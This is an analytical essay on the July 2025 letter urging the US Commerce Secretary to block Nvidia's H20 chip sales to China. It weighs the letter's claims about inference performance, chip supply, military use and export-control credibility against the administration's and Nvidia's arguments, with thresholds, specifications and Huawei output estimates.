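# The July 2025 letter opposing Nvidia H20 chip sales to China

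## The H20 chip and the two policy reversals of 2025

On July 28, 2025, twenty former officials and policy experts wrote to US Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick about the H20, a chip that the American company Nvidia had designed for customers in China to build and run artificial intelligence. Lutnick's department had restricted the chip's export in April, but in mid-July Nvidia announced that sales would resume. The signatories asked Lutnick to reverse course and block the sales, because they expected the chip to help China's AI companies and, through them, its armed forces. The letter was published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an advocacy group whose president, Brad Carson, is the first signatory listed. Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Donald Trump's first term, also signed it. So did Diana Banks Thompson, a Defense Department official in the Obama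 years, as Nextgov noted in *Lawmakers, former officials press Commerce over NVIDIA's chip sales to China*.

### Training, inference and the export rules

Developers train an AI model by using chips to process enormous amounts of data and adjust the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Inference is running the finished model to get an answer. Processing speed (the number of calculations a chip can do each second) usually limits training, while memory bandwidth (the amount of data the chip can read from its memory each second) usually limits inference. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, draws this distinction in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025).

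Memory matters so much for inference because a language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. For every token the chip has to read the model's parameters out of memory, and it does very little arithmetic with each. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, puts the resulting speed limit as a division:

tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ size of the model in memory

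A model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020, reads 2.0 terabytes a second, so it can produce about 14 tokens a second when handling one request at a time, and a faster processor would not raise that rate. Companies with many users group their requests so that a single pass through memory serves all of them, and processing speed then matters again.

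Since 2022, US export rules have targeted chips' processing speed. In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes export rules and issues licenses, first placed export controls on advanced AI chips bound for China in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). BIS cited China's policy of military-civil fusion, which makes civilian technology available to the armed forces. The rule ended sales to China of Nvidia's A100 and its much faster successor, the H100. Nvidia replaced them with the A800 and H800, modified versions for China, which BIS also barred in October 2023. By then Nvidia already had the next replacement, as Fierce Sensors reported in *Nvidia skirts latest US export rules with new GPUs*.

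That replacement was the H20, and its design makes sense only beside the Bureau of Industry and Security's second *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The rule rates a chip by its total processing performance:

total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the numbers

If a chip can work at several bit lengths, its highest total processing performance counts. The rule also uses performance density, which is total processing performance divided by the area of the chip's processor die in square millimeters. The rule covers any data-center chip with a total processing performance of at least 4,800. It also covers chips with a total processing performance of at least 2,400 and a performance density of at least 1.6, or at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. None of these limits applies to memory bandwidth.

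The H20 does 148 trillion operations a second (148 teraflops) on 16-bit numbers, so its total processing performance is 148 × 16 = 2,368, which is 32 below the 2,400 limit. The result is the same at 8 bits, because the chip is twice as fast on numbers half as long. Since 2,368 is above 1,600, Nvidia also had to keep the density under 3.2. The H100's die measures 814 square millimeters, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). If the H20's die is the same size, its density is 2.9.

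| | H20 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Processing speed at 16 bits | 148 teraflops | about 990 teraflops |
| Total processing performance | 2,368 | about 15,800 |
| Performance density | about 2.9 (with an H100-sized die) | about 19.4 |
| Memory | 96 GB | 80 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.0 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s |
| Speed of links to other chips | 900 GB/s | 900 GB/s |

NVIDIA's datasheet lists 1,979 teraflops for the H100 at 16 bits. That figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut for data with many zeros. The export rule counts only the speed without the shortcut, which is half as high.

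The H20 has less than a sixth of the H100's processing speed but about a fifth more memory bandwidth. By the handbook's formula, the 70-billion-parameter model would run at about 24 tokens a second on the H100's bandwidth and about 29 on the H20's. The model is too large to fit on one chip of either type, but splitting it over two doesn't change the ratio. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, said on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* that the H20 has more bandwidth because Nvidia gave it six stacks of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory in the same package as the processor, compared with the H100's five. He said the company "maxed out the specifications that are not controlled".

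*Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023) reported on November 9, 2023 that Nvidia had samples of the H20 ready. The new rule took effect on November 17. The article calls this circumvention and Nvidia calls it compliance, but the chip was legal to sell.

### The April restriction

Nvidia made at least a million H20s in 2024. Heim said many officials in the Biden administration wanted to stop the sales but faced too many competing opinions and ran out of time. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that shook US stock markets. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) treats the restriction that followed in April as a response to DeepSeek. The size of Chinese orders may also have prompted it. On April 2, The Information, a technology news site, reported that ByteDance, Alibaba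 and Tencent had ordered $16 billion worth of H20s.

On April 9 the broadcaster NPR reported that the Trump administration had dropped its plan to restrict the H20 after a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club. According to Nvidia, the government told the company that same day that it would need a license to export the chip to China. On April 14 officials added that the requirement would stay in place indefinitely, according to a Reuters report carried by Fidelity under the headline *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*. Nvidia disclosed the requirement publicly on April 15. Americans for Responsible Innovation had written to Lutnick on April 11 to ask for such a restriction, and the Institute for Progress published a paper with the same demand on April 15, but the government had already imposed one.

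BIS acted through an "is-informed" letter, in which the agency tells a named company that a particular export needs a license. The requirement applies at once, without a new public rule. Because the H20 was under the speed limits, BIS based the letter on a separate provision on end use. That provision requires a license to export even fairly ordinary chips if the buyer will put them into a "supercomputer" in China. The regulations define a supercomputer as a computing system with a capacity of at least 200 petaflops (200,000 teraflops) at 32 bits, or 100 petaflops at 64 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet or less.

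Tao Burga, Arushi Gupta and Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress tried to show, in *The H20 Problem* (2025), that the Chinese orders would almost inevitably break this rule. (Fist later signed the July letter.) Their calculation has three steps:

1. At roughly $12,000 a chip, $16 billion buys about 1.33 million H20s.
2. They rate one H20 at 74 teraflops for 32-bit work. A cluster therefore reaches 200 petaflops with 200,000 ÷ 74, or about 2,700 chips.
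3. To stay under the limit everywhere, the three buyers would have to spread their 1.33 million chips over at least 494 separate clusters.

They also checked the volume. About 2,700 chips fill 338 servers, which fit into 85 racks. With the aisles between them, the racks occupy about 15,300 cubic feet, well within the 41,600.

The figure of 74 teraflops is generous. It is the H20's speed in TF32, a shortened number format that Nvidia offers for AI work, and the same paper lists only 44 teraflops for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. At 44 teraflops, a cluster reaches the limit at about 4,550 chips, and the buyers would need about 294 clusters instead of 494. The racks would still fit into the permitted space. The correction hardly affects the argument, because nobody would expect three internet companies to build 294 small clusters either.

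The argument is weaker on the word "system". Burga, Gupta and Fist reason that companies prefer large clusters because tightly connected chips train large models more efficiently. But the H20 is mainly a chip for inference, which can run on many small, largely independent groups of servers. A note to the legal definition describes a typical supercomputer as thousands of closely coupled cores. It is debatable whether a hall full of H20s handling separate customers' queries meets that description, and the three conceded that it was theoretically possible that no buyer had broken the rule or would break it.

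Burga, Gupta and Fist therefore offered a second piece of evidence, from Tencent. The company's published code for its Hunyuan-Large model mentions H20s. Training that model took a reported 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, which would have taken 2,700 H20s four to nine months. DeepSeek says it trained a model of about the same size in under two months, on 2,048 of the faster H800s. They concluded that Tencent had probably used a bigger cluster than the rule allows. Their suspicion is reasonable, but the instructions that mention H20s cover only fine-tuning, a short last stage of training.

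BIS did not have to prove any of this, because a concern is enough to justify a license requirement. *Lawmakers, Former Officials Call on Trump to Reverse Decision*, in Export Compliance Daily, says the administration acted out of concern that the chips would power Chinese supercomputers. Heim said more bluntly that the administration thought the chip was too good to sell. The supercomputer rule was the available way to restrict it.

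Nvidia initially expected the restriction to cost it about $5.5 billion in charges for chips it could no longer sell and supplies it had promised to buy. The actual charge was $4.5 billion, according to its results for the quarter that ended on April 27 (NVIDIA, 2025). Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s earlier in that quarter, about a tenth of its total revenue, and could not ship another $2.5 billion. It expected to lose about $8 billion in H20 sales the following quarter. The completed and lost sales total $15.1 billion over half a year, so the press figure of $16 billion in Chinese orders looks about right. The completed sales also suggest that some of the 1.33 million chips had reached China before the restriction began.

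### The July announcement

Three months later, the government reversed its policy again. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, met Trump and other officials, and in mid-July the company announced it was applying for licenses to sell the H20 in China. Nextgov reported that Nvidia said the government had promised to approve the licenses and that the company hoped to begin deliveries soon.

Lutnick presented the decision as part of a bargain over rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets and many other products. China dominates the supply, and in early April it had restricted exports in retaliation for US tariffs. Lutnick also made a commercial argument, that it was better to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. But the link to rare earths alarmed many in Congress because it turned a security measure into something to trade. Two leading House Democrats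 complained in *Krishnamoorthi and Meeks to Trump Administration* (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2025) that senior officials had publicly called high-end AI chips a "negotiating chip".

Like the administration, Americans for Responsible Innovation had seen the H20 as a source of leverage. Its April letter to Lutnick recommended the restriction partly because it would give the United States "additional leverage" in the trade dispute, and compared it to China's curbs on rare earths. Such leverage is useful mainly if a government is prepared to give it up for something, as the administration did in July.

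The regulations did not change, as BIS neither lowered a threshold in April nor raised one in July. Nvidia still needed a license for every H20 it exported to China, but it could now expect approval. Brookings remarked that a promise of approval is not the same as approval, and that the government's promise left open how many chips the licenses would cover. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, raised the same uncertainty on July 18 in *Moolenaar Warns Against Undermining U.S. AI Advantage in Nvidia-China Review* (2025), asking Lutnick for a briefing on how the department would handle "potential" applications.

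Axios (2025) reported on July 17 that Americans for Responsible Innovation, which opposed the sale, was circulating a white paper in Congress on the H20's strength at inference, hoping the administration would change its mind again. As of July 27, Nvidia had announced an assurance and license applications, but no license. The agency that would decide on the applications was part of Lutnick's department.

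## What the letter argued and how well its evidence supports it

Nine of the letter's twenty signatories signed as former government officials, and they had served presidents of both parties. Liza Tobin directed China policy at the National Security Council under Trump and then Biden, as Export Compliance Daily noted. David Feith had worked at the same council and at the State Department, and Stewart Baker had been general counsel of the National Security Agency. Most of the others came from think tanks such as the Hudson Institute and the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, though Kyle Bass is an investor at Hayman Capital Management. Oren Cass, who founded the policy group American Compass, objected largely on economic grounds. MacKenzie's press release for the letter, *National Security Leaders Urge Commerce to Restrict H20s*, quotes him as saying that American companies had handed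 over technology for a foothold in China and "were duped, and then discarded".

Some signatories had ties to Americans for Responsible Innovation, which published the letter, that the signature list doesn't show. Satya Thallam signed as a former White House budget official, but a year earlier he was the group's senior vice president for government affairs, according to the Committee on House Administration Democrats' *Short Biography* (2024). Morgan Plummer signed as a former Defense Department official, and the group now lists Plummer as a vice president. These records don't establish whether either of them worked there in July 2025.

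Members of Congress were writing to Lutnick at the same time. Moolenaar's letter of July 18 was the only one from a Republican (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). Krishnamoorthi and Meeks followed on July 27. Five senior Senate Democrats, including Chuck Schumer and Elizabeth Warren, wrote on July 28 (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Top Senate Democrats Sound Alarm on Administration's Decision to Resume AI Chip*, 2025). Two more Democratic senators, Slotkin (2025) and Shaheen (2025), sent letters the next day.

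### Inference and frontier AI

The signatories called the H20 "a potent accelerator of China's frontier AI capabilities", meaning that it would help Chinese companies build the most capable models. They wrote that it outperforms even the H100 at inference, citing *The H20 Problem*, an Institute for Progress paper that one of the signatories, Tim Fist, co-wrote. *The H20 Problem* put the advantage at 20 percent, a figure taken from Patel and colleagues, who published it in November 2023, before Nvidia had started mass-producing the chip.

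The figure is easy to reproduce. If a developer stores a 70-billion-parameter model at 8 bits, or one byte, per parameter, the chip has to read 70 gigabytes for every token:

H20: 4,000 GB per second ÷ 70 GB = 57 tokens per second

H100: 3,350 GB per second ÷ 70 GB = 48 tokens per second

The H20 is 19 percent faster and has more memory left after loading the model. A chip needs that memory for the key-value cache, which holds intermediate results for all the text so far and grows with every token.

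But this is the speed for one request at a time. When a company groups enough of its users' requests together, the processor becomes the limit. Each token takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition), or 140 billion operations for this model. Dividing each chip's 8-bit processing speed by that number gives the most tokens it could produce per second.

| 70-billion-parameter model at 8 bits | H20 | H100 |
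|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second, one request | 57 | 48 |
| Most tokens per second the processor allows | about 2,100 | about 14,100 |
| Requests at once before the processor is the limit | about 37 | about 295 |
| Memory left after loading the model | 26 GB | 10 GB |

The H100 catches up with the H20 at about 44 simultaneous requests. At a few hundred, it produces nearly seven times as much, provided the servers have enough memory for all the caches.

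These ideal figures leave out the time a chip spends reading the caches, which is most of the total time for long texts. Each request has its own cache, so grouping requests doesn't reduce the reading time per request. Somala therefore made a narrower claim than the signatories in *Ban the H20*, a guest article for ChinaTalk. He wrote that the H20 produces 20 percent more tokens per second, with 25 percent less delay between them, when it handles few requests at once. He also wrote that DeepSeek had found a way to shrink the cache by more than 90 percent, which makes processing speed the limit again for short and medium-length tasks. Memory still limits long tasks, including much of the work done by reasoning models and by agents, AI systems that carry out many steps on their own.

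The signatories' claim is too broad. It is roughly right for the long reasoning that worried them, but wrong for a heavily used chatbot answering short questions.

In training, which is limited mainly by processing speed, the H100 is almost seven times as fast as the H20. At the same efficiency, 2,700 H100s would have trained Tencent's Hunyuan-Large in about two and a half to six weeks, while the same number of H20s would have needed four to nine months. Burga, Gupta and Fist acknowledged in a footnote that H100s are "much better" for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large amount of text.

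A chip that trains slowly can still speed up frontier AI, because developers now use inference to improve their models. In reinforcement learning, a model uses inference to attempt a problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model's parameters to make the successful ones more likely. Developers also train models on synthetic data written by other models. Somala describes a loop in which a reasoning model writes worked solutions, the developer trains a base model on them, and the resulting stronger model writes better solutions. A Chinese company could use H20s to generate the solutions and save its faster chips for adjusting the parameters. *The H20 Problem* cites analysts who expected inference to use 4.5 times as much computing as training by 2026.

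It is less clear how much the H20 had already contributed by July 2025. Moolenaar wrote that H20s "directly enabled" R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model, and cited his own committee's report. But DeepSeek says it trained V3, the model R1 was built on, on H800s. On that account, H20s could have contributed only to the later, inference-heavy stage of R1's development, if at all.

The administration had a lower opinion of the chip. The Hill reported that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, called it "heavily deprecated" and that Lutnick called it Nvidia's "fourth best". Both descriptions fit its processing speed. Moolenaar thought the relevant comparison was with the chips China can make for itself in quantity, chiefly Huawei's.

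### Chip supply for American buyers

The signatories also argued that "every H20 chip shipped to China requires scarce resources" that could have gone into chips for American developers. Their most striking evidence was a finding that projected US data center demand would take 90 percent of the world's chip supply through 2030, for which they cited a news article. The finding comes from a study of electricity demand that the consultancy London Economics International wrote for the Southern Environmental Law Center, *Uncertainty and upward bias are inherent in data center electricity demand projections* (2025).

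London Economics International wanted to show that utilities overestimate how much power data centers will need, so that households may end up paying for power plants nobody uses. One reason is that developers ask several utilities to connect the same planned facility. To see whether the forecasts were believable, the consultancy converted them into chips:

1. Forecasts for about 77 percent of the US power sector show data center demand rising by 57 gigawatts from 2025 to 2030.
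2. An AI chip, with its share of cooling and other equipment, draws a little over 1,500 watts in 2025 and over 1,750 by 2030. The forecasts therefore imply roughly six million new chips a year.
3. If chip production grows by 10.7 percent a year, all the new chips in the world could use 63 gigawatts.

The United States would have to buy 90 percent of the new supply (57 out of 63), but it accounts for slightly less than half of world demand today. London Economics International called the scenario "unrealistic" and concluded that companies won't build all of the planned data centers.

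The signatories quoted the number correctly and called the scenario unlikely. But they used it as evidence of how badly American companies need chips, when the study's point is that much of the projected demand isn't real. CIO Dive opened its brief on the study by reporting that the projections are "almost certainly overstated".

The assumption of 10.7 percent growth is doubtful too, because AI chip production is growing much faster than the semiconductor industry as a whole. London Economics International considered the assumption generous because the whole industry had grown by 6.1 percent a year. According to the Institute for Progress, the four largest cloud companies planned to spend $320 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, 39 percent more than the year before. If AI chip production grows as fast as that spending, the American share would be well under 90 percent.

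Other evidence of a shortage was stronger, but somewhat old. The signatories cited an October 2024 report that Blackwell, Nvidia's newest line of chips, was sold out for the next twelve months. Slotkin wrote that American companies had waited almost a year for Nvidia's chips in 2024. But even in a shortage, selling H20s to China hurts American buyers only if making them uses capacity that could have made other chips, and most of the H20s in question had already been made.

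Nvidia had 600,000 to 700,000 H20 chips in stock and had just ordered another 300,000, according to a July 29 Reuters report in The Standard, *Nvidia orders 300,000 H20 chips from TSMC due to robust China demand*. (TSMC is the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips.) The finished chips could not be turned into Blackwells. In May, Jensen Huang had said this inventory "cannot be sold or repurposed", as Fortune (2025) reported. Selling it to China would therefore not reduce the supply for American buyers. The letter's claim about "every" chip is wrong for the chips already in stock, which were about two-thirds of the total.

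It may be right for the 300,000 new ones. The signatories probably didn't know about those, since public reports until then were that Nvidia had no immediate plans to make more. Patel and colleagues had pointed out in 2023 that the H20 needs CoWoS, TSMC's technique for packaging a processor together with its memory, and they expected the chip to prolong a shortage of that capacity. But Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia responds to reports that its H20 GPU for China is ending* relayed a later report that Amkor, not TSMC, packages the H20, with memory from Samsung. That would leave less overlap with Blackwell. The 300,000 chips are also only about 2 percent of the more than 14 million AI chips that Moolenaar's letter said American companies would install in 2025.

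Nvidia later denied any trade-off. "Selling H20 has no impact on our ability to supply other NVIDIA products," the company said in TheFly's *Nvidia says rumors of sold out chips categorically false*. It was responding to talk of a shortage, which Huang had encouraged by saying "everything is sold out" on an earnings call. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says its H100, H200 GPUs are not sold out despite Jensen* remarked that the two statements could not both be true. Nvidia's denial is convincing for chips already in stock, but the company gave no capacity figures to support it for new production.

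### Military use

The signatories wrote that they "fully expect" China's People's Liberation Army to use the H20, and the models it supports, for autonomous weapons, surveillance and battlefield decisions. They pointed to military-civil fusion, citing a 2022 paper by Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies. They also attributed to the State Department the view that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations and would probably continue to do so.

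The quotation comes from one senior State Department official, who spoke to Reuters on condition of anonymity in June 2025 for a story NDTV carried as *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls*. The official said that, beyond letting anyone download its models, DeepSeek had provided technology services to military research institutions and appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the Chinese army and related defense organizations. Reuters could not verify the records, and the US government had not put DeepSeek on any trade blacklist. The official also accused DeepSeek of seeking banned chips through shell companies in Southeast Asia, but declined to say whether it had succeeded.

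If the official was right, a leading Chinese AI company works for the armed forces, which is good support for the claim that the army will use Chinese models. But the only Nvidia chip the official named was the H100, so any link between the H20 and the military has to depend on DeepSeek's models. Reuters reported in July that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered many more H20s because they were deploying those models. The signatories didn't use this evidence, and it still describes commercial use. They named no weapon, unit or military project that had used an H20.

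In the letter, published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2025), Krishnamoorthi and Meeks quoted the export control law, which allows the government to restrict goods that would make "a significant contribution to the military potential" of another country, to the detriment of US security. That standard includes future military capability, so it covers a chip that strengthens the companies an army relies on. It is harder to show that the contribution would be significant, and the signatories didn't estimate how much computing the Chinese military needs or how much of it would depend on H20s. Slotkin went further and compared the sale to giving the Soviet Union nuclear material during the Cold War, but an army can get computing power in other ways, while a nuclear bomb can't be made without nuclear material.

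Nvidia's spokesperson told Nextgov that the H20 "will not enhance anyone's military capabilities" and that the administration had "full visibility and authority over every H20 transaction". The first statement is at least as sweeping as anything in the letter, and the company offered no evidence for it. The second concerns sales, and the government can learn from a license application who is buying the chips, but not what the buyer will run on them two years later, or for which customer. Moolenaar asked the Commerce Department how it would keep organizations connected to the army from benefiting, and Shaheen asked what guardrails it had put in place.

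### The credibility of export controls

Finally, the signatories argued that the reversal would damage export controls in general. They wrote that it would confuse allies and competitors, who might think the United States less determined on other questions where trade and security conflict. They added that it might embolden China, or any of the 24 other countries that needed a license for such chips, to ask for more. The letter's six footnotes all belong to earlier arguments, and the signatories gave no source for this one.

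The signatories could have cited the Chinese government. Export Compliance Daily's *China Calls on US to 'Continue' Reversing Export Controls After H20s* (2025) reports that on July 18 a Commerce Ministry spokesperson noted the H20 decision and said Washington should "continue to cancel" its "unreasonable" restrictions. The spokesperson objected in particular to the Bureau of Industry and Security's May guidance, which warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world risked breaking US rules. This statement fits the prediction but is weak evidence for it, because governments routinely ask for restrictions to end. The argument depends on whether the United States would give way to such requests.

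The evidence that American officials had damaged their own credibility is firmer. Krishnamoorthi and Meeks recalled the June 12 congressional testimony of Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security. Meeks asked him whether he had approved any controls to gain leverage in trade talks. Kessler denied it and said the agency based its decisions on "national security and foreign policy interests". A month later Lutnick said the administration had put the chips "in the trade deals with the magnets", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the "negotiating chip" remark. The two Democrats concluded that either the chips were dangerous and the administration was selling them anyway, or they were not dangerous and it had restricted an American company to gain leverage over China.

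Allies could draw the same conclusion, and may wonder whether the Americans will trade the restriction away when Washington next asks them to give up sales to China for the sake of security. The Decoder's *Former officials say Nvidia's H20 chip will aid China's military AI* relayed a Financial Times report that the Commerce Department had instructions to "avoid tough moves on China" before a planned meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping. That report would add to such doubts. Shaheen doubted that the United States had gained anything in return. She wrote that China tightened its own export controls on electric vehicle battery technology on the day of the H20 decision. The administration answered that China had agreed to ease its limits on rare earths.

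### The replies from Nvidia and the Commerce Department

Nvidia called the criticism "misguided" and said it was inconsistent with the AI Action Plan, which Trump had issued the week before. It argued that the H20 would help America "win the support of developers worldwide". The five Senate Democrats thought the sale itself contradicted the plan. Nextgov quotes a passage from the plan that favors them, in which the administration commits to preventing adversaries from using American innovations in ways that undermine national security. Nvidia could answer that selling the H20 would not allow this, but that was the point in dispute.

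The Commerce Department did not respond when Export Compliance Daily asked about the letters, but it gave Combs a statement for *Nvidia defends H20 GPU sales to China amid criticism from Democratic senators*. A spokesperson said that the chips had "flowed freely into China" under Biden and that the Trump administration was the first to require a license for them. Both points are true, but neither explains why a chip that was too dangerous to sell in April was acceptable in July. The spokesperson also promised to consider any license application "carefully", weighing benefits against costs and consulting experts across the government. Nvidia had already announced that the government would grant the licenses. The department had not yet approved them as of July 29, according to Reuters' sources.

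## The case for selling the H20

The Commerce Department promised to weigh benefits against costs but didn't specify the benefits. Administration officials had already described some on television in mid-July, and Nvidia and several outside writers had their own arguments. One writer wanted to sell China far better chips than the H20. Another presented the best case he could find for selling the H20 but still wasn't sure it was right.

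### "Fourth best"

On July 15, 2025, Lutnick told CNBC that the United States sold China "not our second best stuff, not even our third best" (Quartz, *Nvidia celebrated its return to China*). David Sacks agreed that the country should keep its latest chips to itself, but he called the H20 a "deprecated chip" (Lowe, 2025, *US Shouldn't Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says*). In August, in remarks that ChinaTalk played on its podcast, Trump called the H20 "obsolete" and said that China already had an equivalent chip, made by Huawei under another name.

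The argument behind these remarks is that Nvidia could earn billions from hardware that would soon be worth little, while American companies moved on to much faster chips. By Lennart Heim's count, the H20 has a fourteenth of the processing speed of the chips Nvidia was about to release. Chips improve so quickly that even Heim, who opposed the sale, expected nobody to be talking about H20s in five or six years.

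John Moolenaar called this "the wrong comparison" in his July letter for the House Select Committee on the CCP. He thought Lutnick should compare the H20 with the chips that Chinese companies could get at home "at a relevant scale". He also proposed a new export limit that would move over time to stay at "a slight technical improvement over current Chinese chip capability".

Lutnick had described almost the same rule on CNBC. He wanted to stay "one step ahead of what they can build", so that Chinese companies would keep buying. The two men disagreed mainly about whether the H20 met that standard.

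Huawei's best AI chip at the time was the Ascend 910C. It reads 3.2 terabytes a second from memory, Heim said, compared with the H20's 4.0, and no Chinese chip did better. Huawei would also have trouble making more of them, because in December 2024 the United States had barred sales of high-bandwidth memory to China. But the 910C is a much faster processor than the H20. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, says DeepSeek's researchers found that the 910C performs 60 percent as well as an H100. If that ratio holds for processing speed, the 910C is about four times as fast as the H20.

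Trump was wrong that China already had an equivalent to the H20, at least for inference. Moolenaar was also wrong that the H20 "significantly outperforms" anything Huawei can make. Its 25 percent lead in memory bandwidth might even count as the slight improvement he was willing to allow, so his objection depends on the number of chips.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had estimated that Huawei could make about 200,000 advanced chips in 2025. Heim compared this with projected sales of a million H20s and said a sale of 200,000 would be "a vastly different debate". McGuire says the highest public estimates of Huawei's 2025 output are 400,000. The table uses both figures and a 910C processing speed equal to 60 percent of the H100's.

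| | 1 million H20s | 200,000 Ascend 910Cs | 400,000 Ascend 910Cs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing speed at 16 bits | 148 million teraflops | about 119 million | about 238 million |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.0 million TB/s | 0.64 million TB/s | 1.28 million TB/s |

A million H20s would have given China three to six times as much memory bandwidth as Huawei's entire output for the year. They would have added only slightly more processing speed than Huawei at the low estimate of its output, and less at the high estimate. Calling the H20 obsolete is therefore fair for training, but not for a large shipment bought for inference.

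### Keeping Chinese developers on CUDA

Lutnick also said he wanted China to buy the chips so that its developers would "get addicted to the American technology stack". That dependence comes mainly from CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. A company that has written and tuned its software for CUDA has to rework it to switch to Huawei's chips. If the company stays with Nvidia, Huawei loses a sale and a customer who would have found faults in Huawei's software. Sacks argued that selling the chips would take market share from Huawei.

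Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says H20 export controls didn't stop China's AI progress* reported that Nvidia promoted a similar argument by Aaron Ginn, co-founder of the AI company Hydra Host. Ginn wrote that CUDA matters far more than the chips and that Chinese competitors can't easily copy it. He added that China had kept making progress in AI while the restriction was in force from April to July, and that smugglers had brought in a billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips in three months.

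Three months is too short a test, especially since Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s just before the restriction. The smuggling also counts against Ginn's conclusion, because Chinese buyers would hardly have paid smugglers for Nvidia chips if Huawei's had been good enough and plentiful.

Brookings argued that the harder it is for China to buy American chips, the more it will invest in its own, and that a shortage gives Huawei a bigger market and more reason to invest. Brookings also expected phones, laptops, cars and factory equipment to share AI work with data centers. Huawei already sells such devices across Latin America, the Middle East and Africa. If its AI chips come close to Nvidia's, companies there may prefer to buy everything from Huawei. Brookings therefore wanted American companies to sell China highly capable chips, though not the most capable ones, to weaken China's incentive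 to catch up.

Heim agreed that Huawei's software will be worse if fewer people use it, but he expected the switch away from CUDA to be a one-time effort, as it was for Google when it moved to its own chips. He also pointed out that SMIC, the Chinese manufacturer that Huawei relies on, develops its most advanced production largely for smartphone processors, so that work would continue even if nobody in China bought Huawei's Ascend chips. He compared Nvidia to Volkswagen, which sold cars in China for decades without preventing the rise of the Chinese carmaker BYD.

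The administration also couldn't promise the steady supply that would keep Chinese companies dependent on Nvidia. Heim said the large Chinese cloud companies were buying Huawei's Ascend chips alongside Nvidia's because they didn't know when Washington would cut them off. The April restriction had given them good reason to worry about another cutoff, even after the administration reversed it in July.

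David Feith, who signed the July letter, answered the Brookings argument more bluntly in his Senate testimony, *AI and the American Dream* (Feith, 2026). He listed industries that China came to dominate or master without comparable American controls, including high-speed rail, solar panels, batteries and drones. He said looser controls would "subsidize" China's drive for self-reliance instead of preventing it. His examples are good evidence that Beijing backs domestic industry whatever the United States sells. He contrasted them with advanced AI chips, where he said China is struggling because controls deny it "time, tools, know-how, and scale". If he is right, controls slow China down on balance, but Beijing may still be investing more because of them, as Brookings predicted.

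The two sides also mean different things by American leadership. Chris Miller, the author of *Chip War*, said on ChinaTalk that selling AI chips to China helps chipmakers but hurts the American AI companies that compete with Chinese ones. Moolenaar worried that China would use H20s to develop powerful models and give them away, as DeepSeek did with R1. The world would then be running Chinese models developed on American chips, so Lutnick's "technology stack" would have succeeded in chips but failed in models.

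### How much Huawei can make

Jensen Huang often said that export controls had cut Nvidia's share of the Chinese market from 95 percent to 50 percent. Jordan Schneider, ChinaTalk's host, doubted that this meant much for Huawei. If Nvidia's sales in China fell from 95 chips to 5 while its rivals kept selling 5, its share would drop from 95 percent to 50 percent, but the rivals would have gained nothing and China would have 90 fewer chips. Whether Huawei is filling the gap depends on how many chips it makes and how good they are.

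Estimates of Huawei's chip production for 2025 vary. Kessler's was 200,000, while McGuire cites people familiar with Huawei's plans who expected 300,000 to 400,000. The research firm SemiAnalysis thought Huawei could produce as many as 1.5 million dies, the pieces of silicon that go into the chips, but expected only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips because there wasn't enough high-bandwidth memory. Some of the silicon came from the Taiwanese company TSMC, which had illicitly made nearly three million dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024.

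To be safe, McGuire doubled the highest estimate of Huawei's output and assumed 800,000 chips, or 18 percent of the 4.5 million he attributes to Nvidia. But Nvidia's best chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's, so Huawei's total computing power is only about 5 percent of Nvidia's, even counting Nvidia's older models. He expected that figure to fall to 2 percent by 2027, although he assumed Huawei's output would grow to four million chips. Under his middle assumptions, it falls from below 3 percent to 1 percent.

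These percentages compare Huawei with Nvidia's total global production. They are strong evidence that Huawei is not about to overtake Nvidia, but weaker evidence against Brookings's prediction that scarcity would speed up Huawei's growth, because a company can grow quickly while its share of world computing power shrinks.

Huawei has grown quickly. It planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*. The Financial Times' *Huawei's AI chip sales surge as Nvidia stalls in China* put the year's growth in its AI chip sales at 60 percent or more, with large orders for the new Ascend 950PR. By the fall, Huawei's Eric Xu said that Ascend outsold Nvidia in China, according to the Russian site ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). Xu was speaking about his own company,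 but Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, had described the same trend in June.

Huawei is also ahead of the schedule that McGuire used. He wrote in December 2025 that Huawei would have no chip better than Nvidia's H200 until the Ascend 960, due in the last quarter of 2027. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Huawei moved the 960's training version forward by three quarters, which would bring it to early 2027.

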